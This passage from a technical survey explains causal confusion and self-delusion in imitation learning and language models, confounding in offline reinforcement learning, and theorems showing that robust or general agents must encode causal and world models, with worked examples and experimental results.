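According to *What Matters, When?* (2026), robot policies that copy demonstrations still respond to irrelevant objects, even those built on pretrained vision-language models. Some methods correct this without trial and error. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to steer a network's attention towards the relevant parts of an image. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for relevant inputs into a transformer-based robot policy, which outperforms both the original policy and one trained on randomly varied scenes.

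### Treating a guess as evidence

A model can also fail when it has learned to predict the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. An expert who knows θ always opens box θ. A model watches many such games without seeing θ, and correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

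Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information, so it picks box 1 with probability 1/2. Suppose it does. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1|a=1) = P(θ=1)P(a=1|θ=1) / [P(θ=1)P(a=1|θ=1) + P(θ=2)P(a=1|θ=2)] = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The mistake lies in the term P(a|θ), which describes an expert who knows where the prize is. The model chose without knowing θ, so it had the same probability q of picking box 1 wherever the prize was. The correct calculation is

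P(θ=1|do(a=1)) = (½ × q) / (½ × q + ½ × q) = ½.

In general, P(θ|a) is proportional to P(θ)P(a|θ), while P(θ|do(a)) is just P(θ). An agent can therefore learn about θ from the consequences of its action, but not from having taken it. This differs from confounding bias in the clinic's records, because here the model describes the expert accurately and errs only when it treats its own actions as the expert's.

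Consequences may not correct the delusion quickly. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines, one of which pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3, rather than machine 1, is the best by three. But if the imitator counts its own choice as evidence, it also multiplies those odds by six, so they double despite the loss. Such an imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulated runs. In one of them, it played the same wrong machine for the last 18 of 20 rounds, winning four times. An imitator that treated its actions as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three of its runs.

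Online feedback remedies the delusion. The agent acts, the expert then reveals what she would have done in the same situation, and training rewards the agent for giving the expert's action a high probability. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, however many there are. Once the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a game with a different θ. The delusion is harmless, however, if the agent's observations reveal θ anyway.

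Online feedback can fail to teach an agent to look for information that the expert already has. Suppose we add a window to box 1 so that a player can look inside before choosing. An expert who already knows where the prize is never looks. An agent that learns from her feedback will be properly uncertain about θ, but it will not learn to look, so it will win half the time when it could win every time. Researchers in robotics call this kind of loss an imitation gap.

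### Language models

Language models learn from text by people who often knew more than they wrote down. In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions, but training a model only to predict text does not teach it to treat them differently. A firm statement by a knowledgeable writer is evidence that the statement is true, but the same sentence is no evidence if the model produced it by guessing.

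*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tested this with a puzzle in which experts knew a secret combination of levers. A model trained on their games could work out the first ten settings but not the last five. When it played, it acted as if its guesses had solved the puzzle. Training it further on its own outputs reduced the error, because those outputs included guesses that failed.

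More recent studies test whether ordinary language models' earlier mistakes lead to later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted wrong answers into the history of a long task and found that accuracy on the hundredth step fell as the share of errors rose, even for large models. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks in *Contextual Drag* and found that failed attempts in the context reduced performance by 10–20%, and that errors in the new answers tended to have a similar structure to the earlier ones. The effect varies by model. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem with no earlier errors barely predicted its accuracy after two errors (a correlation of 0.13), while for Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73.

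These findings fit the theory, because text that contains mistakes usually comes from writers who make more of them. A model that treats its own mistakes as evidence about the writer would therefore predict more mistakes. But simple copying would produce much the same results. The theory also implies that informative feedback should reduce the problem, but Cheng and colleagues found that neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed it. Self-delusion is therefore probably not the whole explanation. One encouraging result comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong.

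In on-policy self-distillation, a newer training method, a model writes a solution to a problem while a second copy of it, which has seen the answer, scores each word. The first copy then learns to match the second copy's probabilities. Feedback is online, but the teacher knows more than the student, like the expert who never looks through the window. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the results for mathematics. A teacher that knows the answer has no need to write "wait" or "maybe", so the student learns to write these words less often, although they mark the points where it would have reconsidered. In models trained to reason at length, performance fell by up to 17%. The effect depends on the model. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found little change in the number of such turning points in models trained only to follow instructions.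 *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that the method could make models confidently wrong.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing from a teacher whose advice would always succeed if followed. The student has to write a string of identical bits and starts by choosing each bit at random, so for ten bits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher looks at the last bit of the student's finished string and recommends that bit at every position. But the student cannot know its last bit in advance, and from its point of view the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often, so it learns nothing.

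Robert and Qader adopt a criterion from robotics, under which giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it observes. They cite a self-driving system in which the teacher had an exact map of the scene and the student had only a camera. This worked because the camera showed much the same things. They also review a comparison by Yu and colleagues that suggests the same for language models, though the teacher there was a stronger model. Students scored 59.5 on a benchmark when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it had no extra information, and 71.3 when it had hints for each step.

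Online feedback also has advantages that do not depend on hidden information. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that if the expert makes random errors above a certain rate, the data needed to learn from recordings can grow exponentially with the length of the task. It recommends having the expert comment on the learner's own attempts.

### Correcting for what the records omit

Sometimes an agent has only records to learn from. Learning a policy from them is called offline reinforcement learning, and Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) show in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* how confounding can bias it. They recorded a skilled program playing Pong and hid the opponent's side of the screen from the learner. The program tends to aim at the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots at the centre look better to the learner than they are.

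For each action in each situation, the records show what happened only in the cases where the demonstrator took that action. Their correction assumes that in all other cases the action would have led to the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next situation, which is the same reasoning that gave the lower limit of 0.4 for the two switches. The algorithm then chooses the action with the best guaranteed result. Across 12 Atari games with parts of the screen hidden, it averaged 1.04 after a million steps, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. A standard algorithm trained on the same kind of records averaged 0.10.

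Confounding may explain only part of this large gap. A standard learner that played the masked games itself, and so had no confounding, scored 0.13 after a million steps. It usually began to improve after about three million. Li and colleagues argue that more confounded data will not fix the problem, and they suspect that confounding also affects the human ratings used to train language models. They tested only games.

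Other corrections need extra information, such as an instrument, which is a variable that influences the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose a clinic sends reminder letters to randomly chosen patients, and the letters raise drug use from 20% to 70% and the recovery rate from 40% to 50%. If the letters discouraged nobody from taking the drug, the 10-point gain must come from the 50% of patients who took it because of them, so the drug raised those patients' recovery rate by 20 points. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) applies related methods from econometrics to copying experts. It also lets the learner use the history of a task to infer some of what the expert could see.

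A proxy is a noisy measurement of the hidden factor. In three simulated environments, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that policies using proxies did better than standard ones, and that their advantage grew as the confounding got stronger. An agent can also start from confounded records and then experiment, rather than use the records in place of experiments. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses such records to give a simulated robot extra guidance while it learns by acting, even though the robot cannot sense one of the joint angles the recorded policy relied on.

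If no instrument or proxy is available, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influence the choice of action, then calculate the range of results that limit allows. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the policy whose worst possible result under such a limit is best. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an evaluation if the range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide.

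The clinic with the two treatments shows why choosing the option with the best worst case may not be enough. With no limit on the hidden factors, the records imply that treatment 1 would cure between 30% and 50% of all patients, and treatment 0 between 0% and 80%. A cautious agent would choose treatment 1 because it cures at least 30%. Treatment 1 in fact cures exactly 30%, and the agent would never discover that treatment 0 cures 40%. A randomised trial with about 350 patients on each treatment would probably reveal the difference.

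## Must an agent that adapts to changed conditions have learned a causal model?

An agent whose actions count as experiments has the right kind of data for learning causes, but it may not need to learn them. The agent that earned a point whenever switch Y was on could simply always turn X on. An agent that keeps doing well after its world changes seems much more likely to know how that world works, and researchers have tried to prove that it must.

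The good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, was an early attempt to answer this question. It shows only that one of the best possible controllers of a system chooses its actions as a fixed function of the system's state. People often take the theorem to mean that any good controller must have a model of the system. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) object that this reading takes some imagination, because the function may be trivial. For example, "always turn X on" is a function that gives the same action in every state, so it does not model the system.

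Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, prove a more demanding theorem. Under their assumptions, an agent that performs well after any of a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its design and training. A LessWrong post, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, calls this the "Causal Good Regulator Theorem". Earlier researchers had worked out what causal knowledge one needs to carry conclusions from one environment to another, but they assumed that everything the agent takes for granted can be written as facts about a causal graph. Neural networks have many other biases, which might be enough for them to adapt without causal knowledge, and Richens and Everitt wanted a proof that did not rule this out from the start.

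### The task and the changes

The theorems concern a single decision. The agent sees some of the variables in its environment, chooses an option, and receives a utility (a numerical payoff) that depends on its choice and on the environment. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor who assesses patients' risk from their symptoms and medical history moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She knows about the treatment, but she can't retrain by making random decisions and watching what happens to patients.

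Richens and Everitt represent such changes as local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where the function f doesn't depend on any other variable. It could fix the variable at one value, add 3 to it, or swap its on and off values. They avoid more general changes because those presuppose some of the causal structure. For example, making Y depend on X would create a loop if Y is a cause of X. They also allow mixtures of local interventions, each carried out with some probability. Adding random noise to a variable is one example.

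The main theorem needs these assumptions:

- The list of environment variables includes every common cause of any two variables on it, although the agent need not observe them all.
- We know this list and the utility function, and the utility function never changes.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise one fixed policy would be right everywhere, and the agent would not have to know anything.
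- The agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that matters for its utility. This is true of a classifier that labels images but not of most robots.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, and does well under every mixture of local interventions, including changes that hide some of its usual inputs.

Letting the agent know about the change makes the theorem more general, because an agent that copes without this information could also cope with it by ignoring it.

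By Theorem 1, if an agent responds optimally to every such change, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. That influence can be direct, or it can run through other variables or through what the agent sees. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, this result holds for "almost all" environments. In one exception, the payoff depends only on the average of Y, and X changes only how widely Y varies, so the agent can ignore X.

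By Theorem 2, an agent's policies determine an approximate causal model even if the agent has some regret. Theorem 3 is the converse, and was already well known for exact models. Anyone who has the causal model can compute the best policy after any of these changes, for any utility function over the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the resulting regret is small.

### How an agent's choices reveal a causal model

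The proof is a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices, and the two switches can illustrate it. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y is on. It can't see either switch, but we tell it what we are doing to them. A correct bet of "on" earns 7 points, a correct bet of "off" earns 1 point, and a wrong bet earns nothing. If Y is on with probability p, then betting "on" earns 7p points on average and betting "off" earns 1−p, a difference of 8p−1 points in favor of "on".

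We want to find out what p is after we set X to 1, and all we can observe are the agent's bets. We tell the agent that we will set X to 1 with probability q and will otherwise switch Y off, and we repeat this offer with many values of q. When q is close to 0, Y is almost certainly off and the agent bets "off". When q is 1, it bets "on". At some value in between its choice flips, and there the two bets must be equally good:

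q × (8p − 1) − (1 − q) × 1 = 0

Suppose the flip comes at q = 0.25. Then 8p − 1 = 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the bet on "on" is 3 points ahead after the first intervention and 1 point behind after the second. The ratio of these differences is −3, or −(1 − q)/q in general. Because we know the payoffs, we can also solve for p, which is 0.5.

The same method works if we set X to 0 or leave the switches alone instead of setting X. An agent that bets optimally in each of the three models would flip as follows.

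| What we mix with switching Y off | Flip in model A | P(Y=1) this implies | Flip in models B and C | P(Y=1) this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the switches alone | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Setting X to 1 | 0.156 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Setting X to 0 | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In model A the flips differ between the last two rows, so X affects Y. We can now work out how often X is on, even though the payoff does not depend directly on X. "On" is ahead by 5.4 points when X is on and by 0.6 points when X is off. With the switches left alone it is ahead by 3 points, halfway between the two, so X must be on half the time.

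Richens and Everitt's general proof works backwards in the same way. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility, then finds their causes, then the causes of those. To find a variable's direct causes, it sets the other variables to every combination of values and checks which of them affect it. Richens and Everitt find this surprising, because we measure only the agent's decision yet learn how hidden variables affect each other.

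The table does not distinguish model B from model C. In both, X has no effect on Y and the payoff doesn't depend on X, so the agent can bet perfectly without knowing anything about X. However, model C also has a hidden coin that affects Y, and the theorem's list of variables has to include it. The agent would therefore have to bet correctly when told that somebody had set the coin, even though it never sees the coin, and those bets would reveal the arrow from the coin to Y.

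### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with some regret may flip in the wrong place. If the betting agent can lose up to 0.1 points on average compared with the best bet, and the correct flip is at 0.25, it could flip anywhere between 0.225 and 0.275. We would then estimate p at between 0.45 and 0.56 instead of 0.5. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret the error in each probability grows at most in proportion to the regret. This uncertainty may hide weak causal effects. Their method leaves out any arrow it can't confirm, so it may miss real arrows but does not add false ones.

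All of the information comes from the flips, where the two bets are almost equally good and a mistake adds the least regret. An agent could flip in quite the wrong places and still have a low average regret on a benchmark, so its regret has to be small under every mixture.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden on-off variables, one of which caused the other, and a decision with two options. The procedure had to find which variable was the cause and estimate the probabilities. When the agent's permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two options (measured before any change), the procedure identified the cause correctly in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The error appeared to grow more slowly than the regret.

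This is encouraging for the extraction method, but the agents were not trained. The researchers computed the best decision in each environment and had the simulated agent choose at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted regret. The test therefore shows that researchers can recover a causal model from somewhat careless choices in very small environments, but it is not evidence about what learning systems contain.

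### When actions change the environment

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment excludes most of what people mean by acting. Richens and Everitt thought it mainly simplified their proofs, and expected their result to hold without it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that it does in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Mediation means that an action affects the utility through the environment. For example, an AI system that controls a sprinkler might earn points for wet grass and lose points for using water, so its decision affects its score partly by changing whether the grass is wet.

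Mediation makes the flips harder to interpret because each option now has its own probabilities as well as its own payoffs. An earlier workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives an algorithm and a small example. The agent's action influences a variable B, B may influence another variable A, and the agent gets one point if its action matches A. All three are either 0 or 1. We first set B to 0, which also stops the action from influencing it. Suppose A is then 0 in 70% of cases, so action 0 is ahead by 0.4 points on average. We mix this intervention with one that sets A to 1, under which action 1 is ahead by a full point. The agent's choice flips when we set B to 0 in a fraction q=5/7 of cases and A to 1 in the rest, and we can calculate the 70% from that value. If we then set B to 1 and the same procedure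 shows that A is 0 in only 10% of cases, B affects A.

The workshop algorithm requires advance knowledge of which variables the action directly affects, and how strongly. This is a large concession if the aim is to show that agents know what their own actions do. It matters less when the agent acts repeatedly, because the algorithm then covers two consecutive time steps and treats the earlier action as one more variable in the environment. It still requires any effects an action has within its own time step as input, but it can infer the effects on the next one. Combining these results gives the transition function, which is the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

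The extraction is possible only if the agent chooses correctly even after somebody has overridden its previous action, and if the environment works the same way over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of irrigation on a farm, which would appear to have no effect on soil moisture if someone studied only two consecutive days in the rainy season. The workshop version also covers only agents that respond optimally, so it doesn't show how much regret an agent could have before the extraction fails.

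If several agents share an environment, a single robust agent can be enough to recover the whole causal model, which can then be used to compute the best policies for the others. In an interview with AIhub, Ceriscioli suggests that a new drone might learn faster if it started with causal knowledge extracted from a well-trained rover working in the same place.

### From the theorems to real agents

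The theorems describe what a robust agent must have learned. As Richens and Everitt acknowledge, the theorems don't show that rewarding an agent, or letting it interact with the world, will make it robust. An agent rewarded for doing well in many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model, because it can't generalise without one. But it can't learn the model if several causal models fit its training data equally well.

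In the betting game, a passive predictor that has seen only records of the untouched switches cannot tell model A from model B, so it has to follow the same betting rule in both. We now offer it the mixture that sets X to 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise switches Y off. "On" is the better bet by 0.28 points in model A, and "off" is better by 0.2 points in model B. Even if the learner randomizes its bets with the best possible probabilities, its average regret will be more than 0.11 points in at least one of the two models. The theorem therefore gives the causal critique some support, since it implies that a system without causal information cannot be robust to all of these changes.

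Experiments are not necessarily the only source of the missing information. Richens and Everitt discuss a classifier that predicts a label from some features, in a world where the label causes the features. Records from one environment may not reveal this causal direction. But if the classifier also gets unlabelled examples from a new environment in which something has altered the labels, the features will have changed too, and that change may reveal the direction.

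No real agent is robust to every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including the hidden ones. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that this is a very large set of changes. They expect that an agent which copes with fewer of them would still have learned some of the causal model, but they do not prove how much. The amount surely depends on which changes the agent copes with. For example, an agent that bets correctly whenever we set Y needs to know nothing about X, however many times we test it. Mixtures of local interventions also exclude some changes, such as new variables appearing or a biased selection of the cases the agent sees.

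The answer also depends on what it means to have learned a causal model. Richens and Everitt formally claim that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to one, meaning that anyone with the policy could answer every causal question that the model answers. This is a claim about the agent's behaviour. An agent in model A might store the numbers 0.156 and 0.625, bet "on" whenever q is above the relevant one, and represent nothing else about the effect of X on Y. Someone who knows the payoffs can calculate from these numbers how X affects Y, but the agent may never do so.

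Changing the payoffs would distinguish such an agent from one that uses a causal model. If a correct bet on "on" paid 2 points instead of 7, the flip after setting X to 1 should move from 0.156 to 0.417. An agent that reasons with a causal model could work this out immediately, while the agent with the stored numbers would still flip at 0.156. The theorem doesn't require success on this test, because it assumes a fixed utility function. Theorem 3 shows that the policy contains the information needed for other tasks, but an agent can have that information without being able to use it.

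Richens and Everitt point to evidence that trained networks sometimes build usable internal models. One network, trained only to predict legal moves in the game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers edited that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. Unlike the theorem, this evidence is based on examining the inside of the network.

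An agent can also adapt well without having learned anything relevant before the change. Suppose an agent responds to every change by trying each bet a thousand times and then keeping to the better one. It would switch bets at nearly the right points, and we could reconstruct the causal model from its settled choices. But it stores only the average payoff of each bet, and it starts again after each change. The causal information is in the environments we put it in. Richens and Everitt's claim about what agents must know covers those that adapt without retraining, so this example does not contradict it. Their reconstruction method does work on an agent like this one, and they propose using doctors who adapt by trial and error as a source of causal knowledge. Before crediting a real system with a causal model because it adapts, we would therefore have to check how much it was able to learn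 after the change.

Real agents also have to work out for themselves what has changed, which can be difficult. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that lands heads three quarters of the time after some alteration. The alteration might turn half of the tails into heads, or it might turn all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. The results would look the same. The difference would matter if something later made the underlying coin always land heads, because the agent would then see heads every time under the first alteration but only half the time under the second.

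One planning method keeps a probability for each combination of a possible state and a possible change, and updates these probabilities after every observation. It provably preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning methods for partly hidden environments rely on. An agent with a causal model can therefore, in principle, plan well while it is still finding out what has changed. But the method is given a causal model at the start, so it does not show how an agent could learn one.

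Nobody can yet use these results to extract a causal model from a large trained system. The workshop algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 on-off variables, finding the direct causes of one can mean setting the other 19 in more than 500,000 combinations and testing the agent's choices many times for each. Ceriscioli told AIhub in April 2026 that the algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose, as part of a proof, and that he and his colleagues hoped to develop a version that scales.

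## Must an agent that can reach many goals have learned what its actions do?

The adaptation theorems concern an agent whose world changes while its payoffs stay the same. We can also keep the world fixed and change the agent's goals. A household robot that can fetch a cup, water a plant and lock the door, in whatever order its owner asks, seems to need some knowledge of what its actions do.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent must have learned what its actions do. Model-based agents learn to predict the results of their actions and use the predictions to plan, while model-free agents learn directly which action to take. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently without representing it. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an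 agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an approximate world model, however it was trained.

### The environment and the goals

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. At each step the agent chooses between at least two actions, and the transition function gives a fixed probability for each next state. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, so it can recover from any mistake.

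A simple goal requires one of a given set of states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of simple goals in it. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair would probably fail, the robot should look for an engineer.

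The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ=0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem assumes the agent stays within this limit for every goal up to depth n.

### Reading a probability from the agent's first move

Suppose that pressing a button in a room opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and we want to recover this number from the agent's choices. We ask the agent to press the button ten times, returning to the room after each press. If it first moves left, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most k times, and if it first moves right, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than k times. The agent can always get back to the room and has no time limit, so its chance of success depends only on which way it moves first.

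| k | Hatch opens at most k times | Hatch opens more than k times | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An agent that always takes the better bet switches from right to left at k=3, so we estimate the probability at 3/10. An agent with δ=0.5 may take the worse bet if that bet's chance of winning is at least half the better one's. It could therefore switch at k=2, 3 or 4, so our estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

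Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. We need only the agent's first move each time, so the agent never has to carry out the task. As with the adaptation theorems, an agent that had only memorised the right choices would count as having a model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. The conclusion allows for model-free training to produce a general agent, but that agent's policy would have a world model encoded in it.

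### How accurate the model has to be

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For P=0.5 and goals up to depth 51, the error is at most 0.1 if δ=0. If δ=0.75, so that the agent may succeed only a quarter as often as the best policy, the error is at most 0.2. Raising the depth to 201 would lower this bound to 0.1. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have a fairly accurate model if it meets the same δ on long enough goals.

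The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For P=0.01, depth 51 and δ=0, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. Depth 51 allows 25 attempts, because the first move uses one simple goal and each attempt uses two. An event with probability 0.01 has a 78% chance of never occurring in 25 attempts, so the best bet is that it won't occur, which is also the best bet if the event is impossible. An agent could therefore make the best bet every time without having learned that the event can happen. This is harmless for most purposes, but some rare effects, such as a drug's fatal side effects, matter a great deal.

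The bound gives no information when n=1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that this is not a weakness of their method. If an agent must achieve each goal at the very next step, even an optimal policy puts no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result. If pressing the button opens the hatch more often than kicking it does, the agent should press, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. With the longer goals, the agent must compare two results of the same action, so the right choice depends on the probability itself.

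### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. They then estimated the transition function from the agents' choices and compared it with the true one.

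| Maximum number of repetitions in a bet | Mean error, agents with 500 steps | Mean error, agents with 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Longer bets helped at first and then made almost no difference, whereas more experience helped a lot. This would be expected if the procedure recovers whatever model the agent acts on. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently on a mistaken model, the procedure returns that model. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03. The extraction therefore seems to have lost very little of what the agents had learned.

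All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the low errors are better than the theorem guarantees. However, the agents were model-based, so each one estimated a transition function from its experience and used it to calculate its choices. The experiment shows that one can recover a world model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it does not test whether a model-free agent would have learned one.

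### Agents that randomise or sometimes fail

It is probably normal for an agent to fail badly at some goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent chooses its actions deterministically from the current state and goal alone, and is not optimal, then no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can accumulate. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to get through each step of a task will succeed less than half as often over 69 steps. One therefore can't assume that the failure rate δ stays fixed as the depth n grows, and the accuracy of the recovered model depends on both.

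Lu and colleagues instead give a guarantee for one transition at a time, using only goals that test that transition. With a failure rate of 0.1 on those goals, n=50 and P=0.5, the error is at most about 0.044. An agent might know a few crucial steps accurately, such as how to log in to a website, and be wrong about much else. Their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it is useful for checking an agent in a known environment but not for exploring an unknown one.

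*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the assumption in another way, by limiting only the agent's average regret. It uses bets like those above and also allows the agent to choose at random. The proof relies on how much choosing the worse bet reduces the chance of success. When the two bets have chances of 51% and 49%, the reduction is only 4% of the best value. When they have chances of 80% and 20%, it is 75%. An agent with low average regret can therefore choose either bet when the odds are nearly even, but must rarely choose the worse one when they are lopsided, and this is enough to locate the point where it should switch. The guarantee is also an average over all transitions, so the recovered model could still be badly wrong about a few of them.

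Randomising makes an agent's knowledge harder to recover. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices reveal nothing about what it knows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore requires δ to be below 0.5 when agents may randomise. The bound is also looser for these agents. At P=0.5, depth 51 and δ=0.25, it is about 0.22, compared with 0.12 for an agent that does not randomise.

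Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most three openings in ten presses" covers 176 different sequences of results, and the agent has to understand all of them as one goal. A simpler choice is between one success and a run of failures. In the hatch example, one success has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row 0.343, and four in a row 0.240. An agent that makes no mistakes would therefore bet on three failures over one success, but on one success over four failures. These two choices alone place P between 0.28 and 0.32. Richens and colleagues used bets of this kind in their experiment, and Cifuentes proves that for an optimal agent the error shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n.

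### Agents that cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it can't see the full state of its environment. Cifuentes and Nayebi give answers that at first seem to conflict. Cifuentes proves that the agent's choices still reveal the true transition function, even if every state looks the same to the agent, while Nayebi argues that the choices need not reveal it.

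The difference comes from how they define success. Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the hidden states. An agent that can't tell where it is may wander at random and will eventually have pressed the button ten times in the right room. Its only real decision is the first move, and to get that right it has to know how often the hatch opens. The agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, which is a strange kind of competence. Cifuentes acknowledges this and notes that if goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true transition function. The result might also fail if slow success counted for less, because wandering would then no longer be the best policy.

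Nayebi's goals concern future observations, so when some of the state is hidden, an agent must keep a memory that predicts what it will see, but it doesn't have to learn the mechanism behind those observations. For example, imagine a sealed box with a button and a lamp that flashes on every third press. To bet on whether the next press will light the lamp, an agent has to remember how many presses it has made since the last flash, because the lamp is off after both the first and second presses. But the box could contain a wheel with three positions that lights the lamp at one of them, or a wheel with six positions that lights it at two opposite ones. No sequence of presses could distinguish these wheels, so even a perfect agent doesn't need to know which one is inside.

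Nayebi quantifies what an agent loses by forgetting. Two histories can end with the same observation, yet the lamp will light with probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must make the same bet, or randomise with the same odds. Averaged over the two histories, it loses 37.5% of the success it could have had. An agent with low regret must therefore have different memories after these histories.

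An agent's choice between betting on "on" and "off" doesn't show exactly how likely it thinks "on" is, because "on" is the better bet whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi instead lets the agent choose between betting on an outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. The point at which the agent switches gives an estimate of the probability it assigns to the outcome.

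### Agents not told which environment they face

An agent may also see its state perfectly but not know what its actions currently do. The adaptation theorems assume that the agent knows what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, so the agent has to infer its environment from its experience so far. When good policies for two environments pass through the same state but must act differently there, an agent that is close enough to optimal in both must have a different memory at that state in each environment. Its memory need not distinguish environments in which the same action would work.

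They tested this in a simulated T-shaped maze. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or lower arm. It knows which arm, but in one version of the maze the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and it isn't told which version it is in. Guessing at the fork would succeed half the time. After 5,000 training episodes, an agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. An agent that also saw its last few positions and actions succeeded 88% of the time. Two agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. A recurrent agent that was told the version also reached only 78%, so the recurrent agents' remaining failures may be due to the difficulty of training them.

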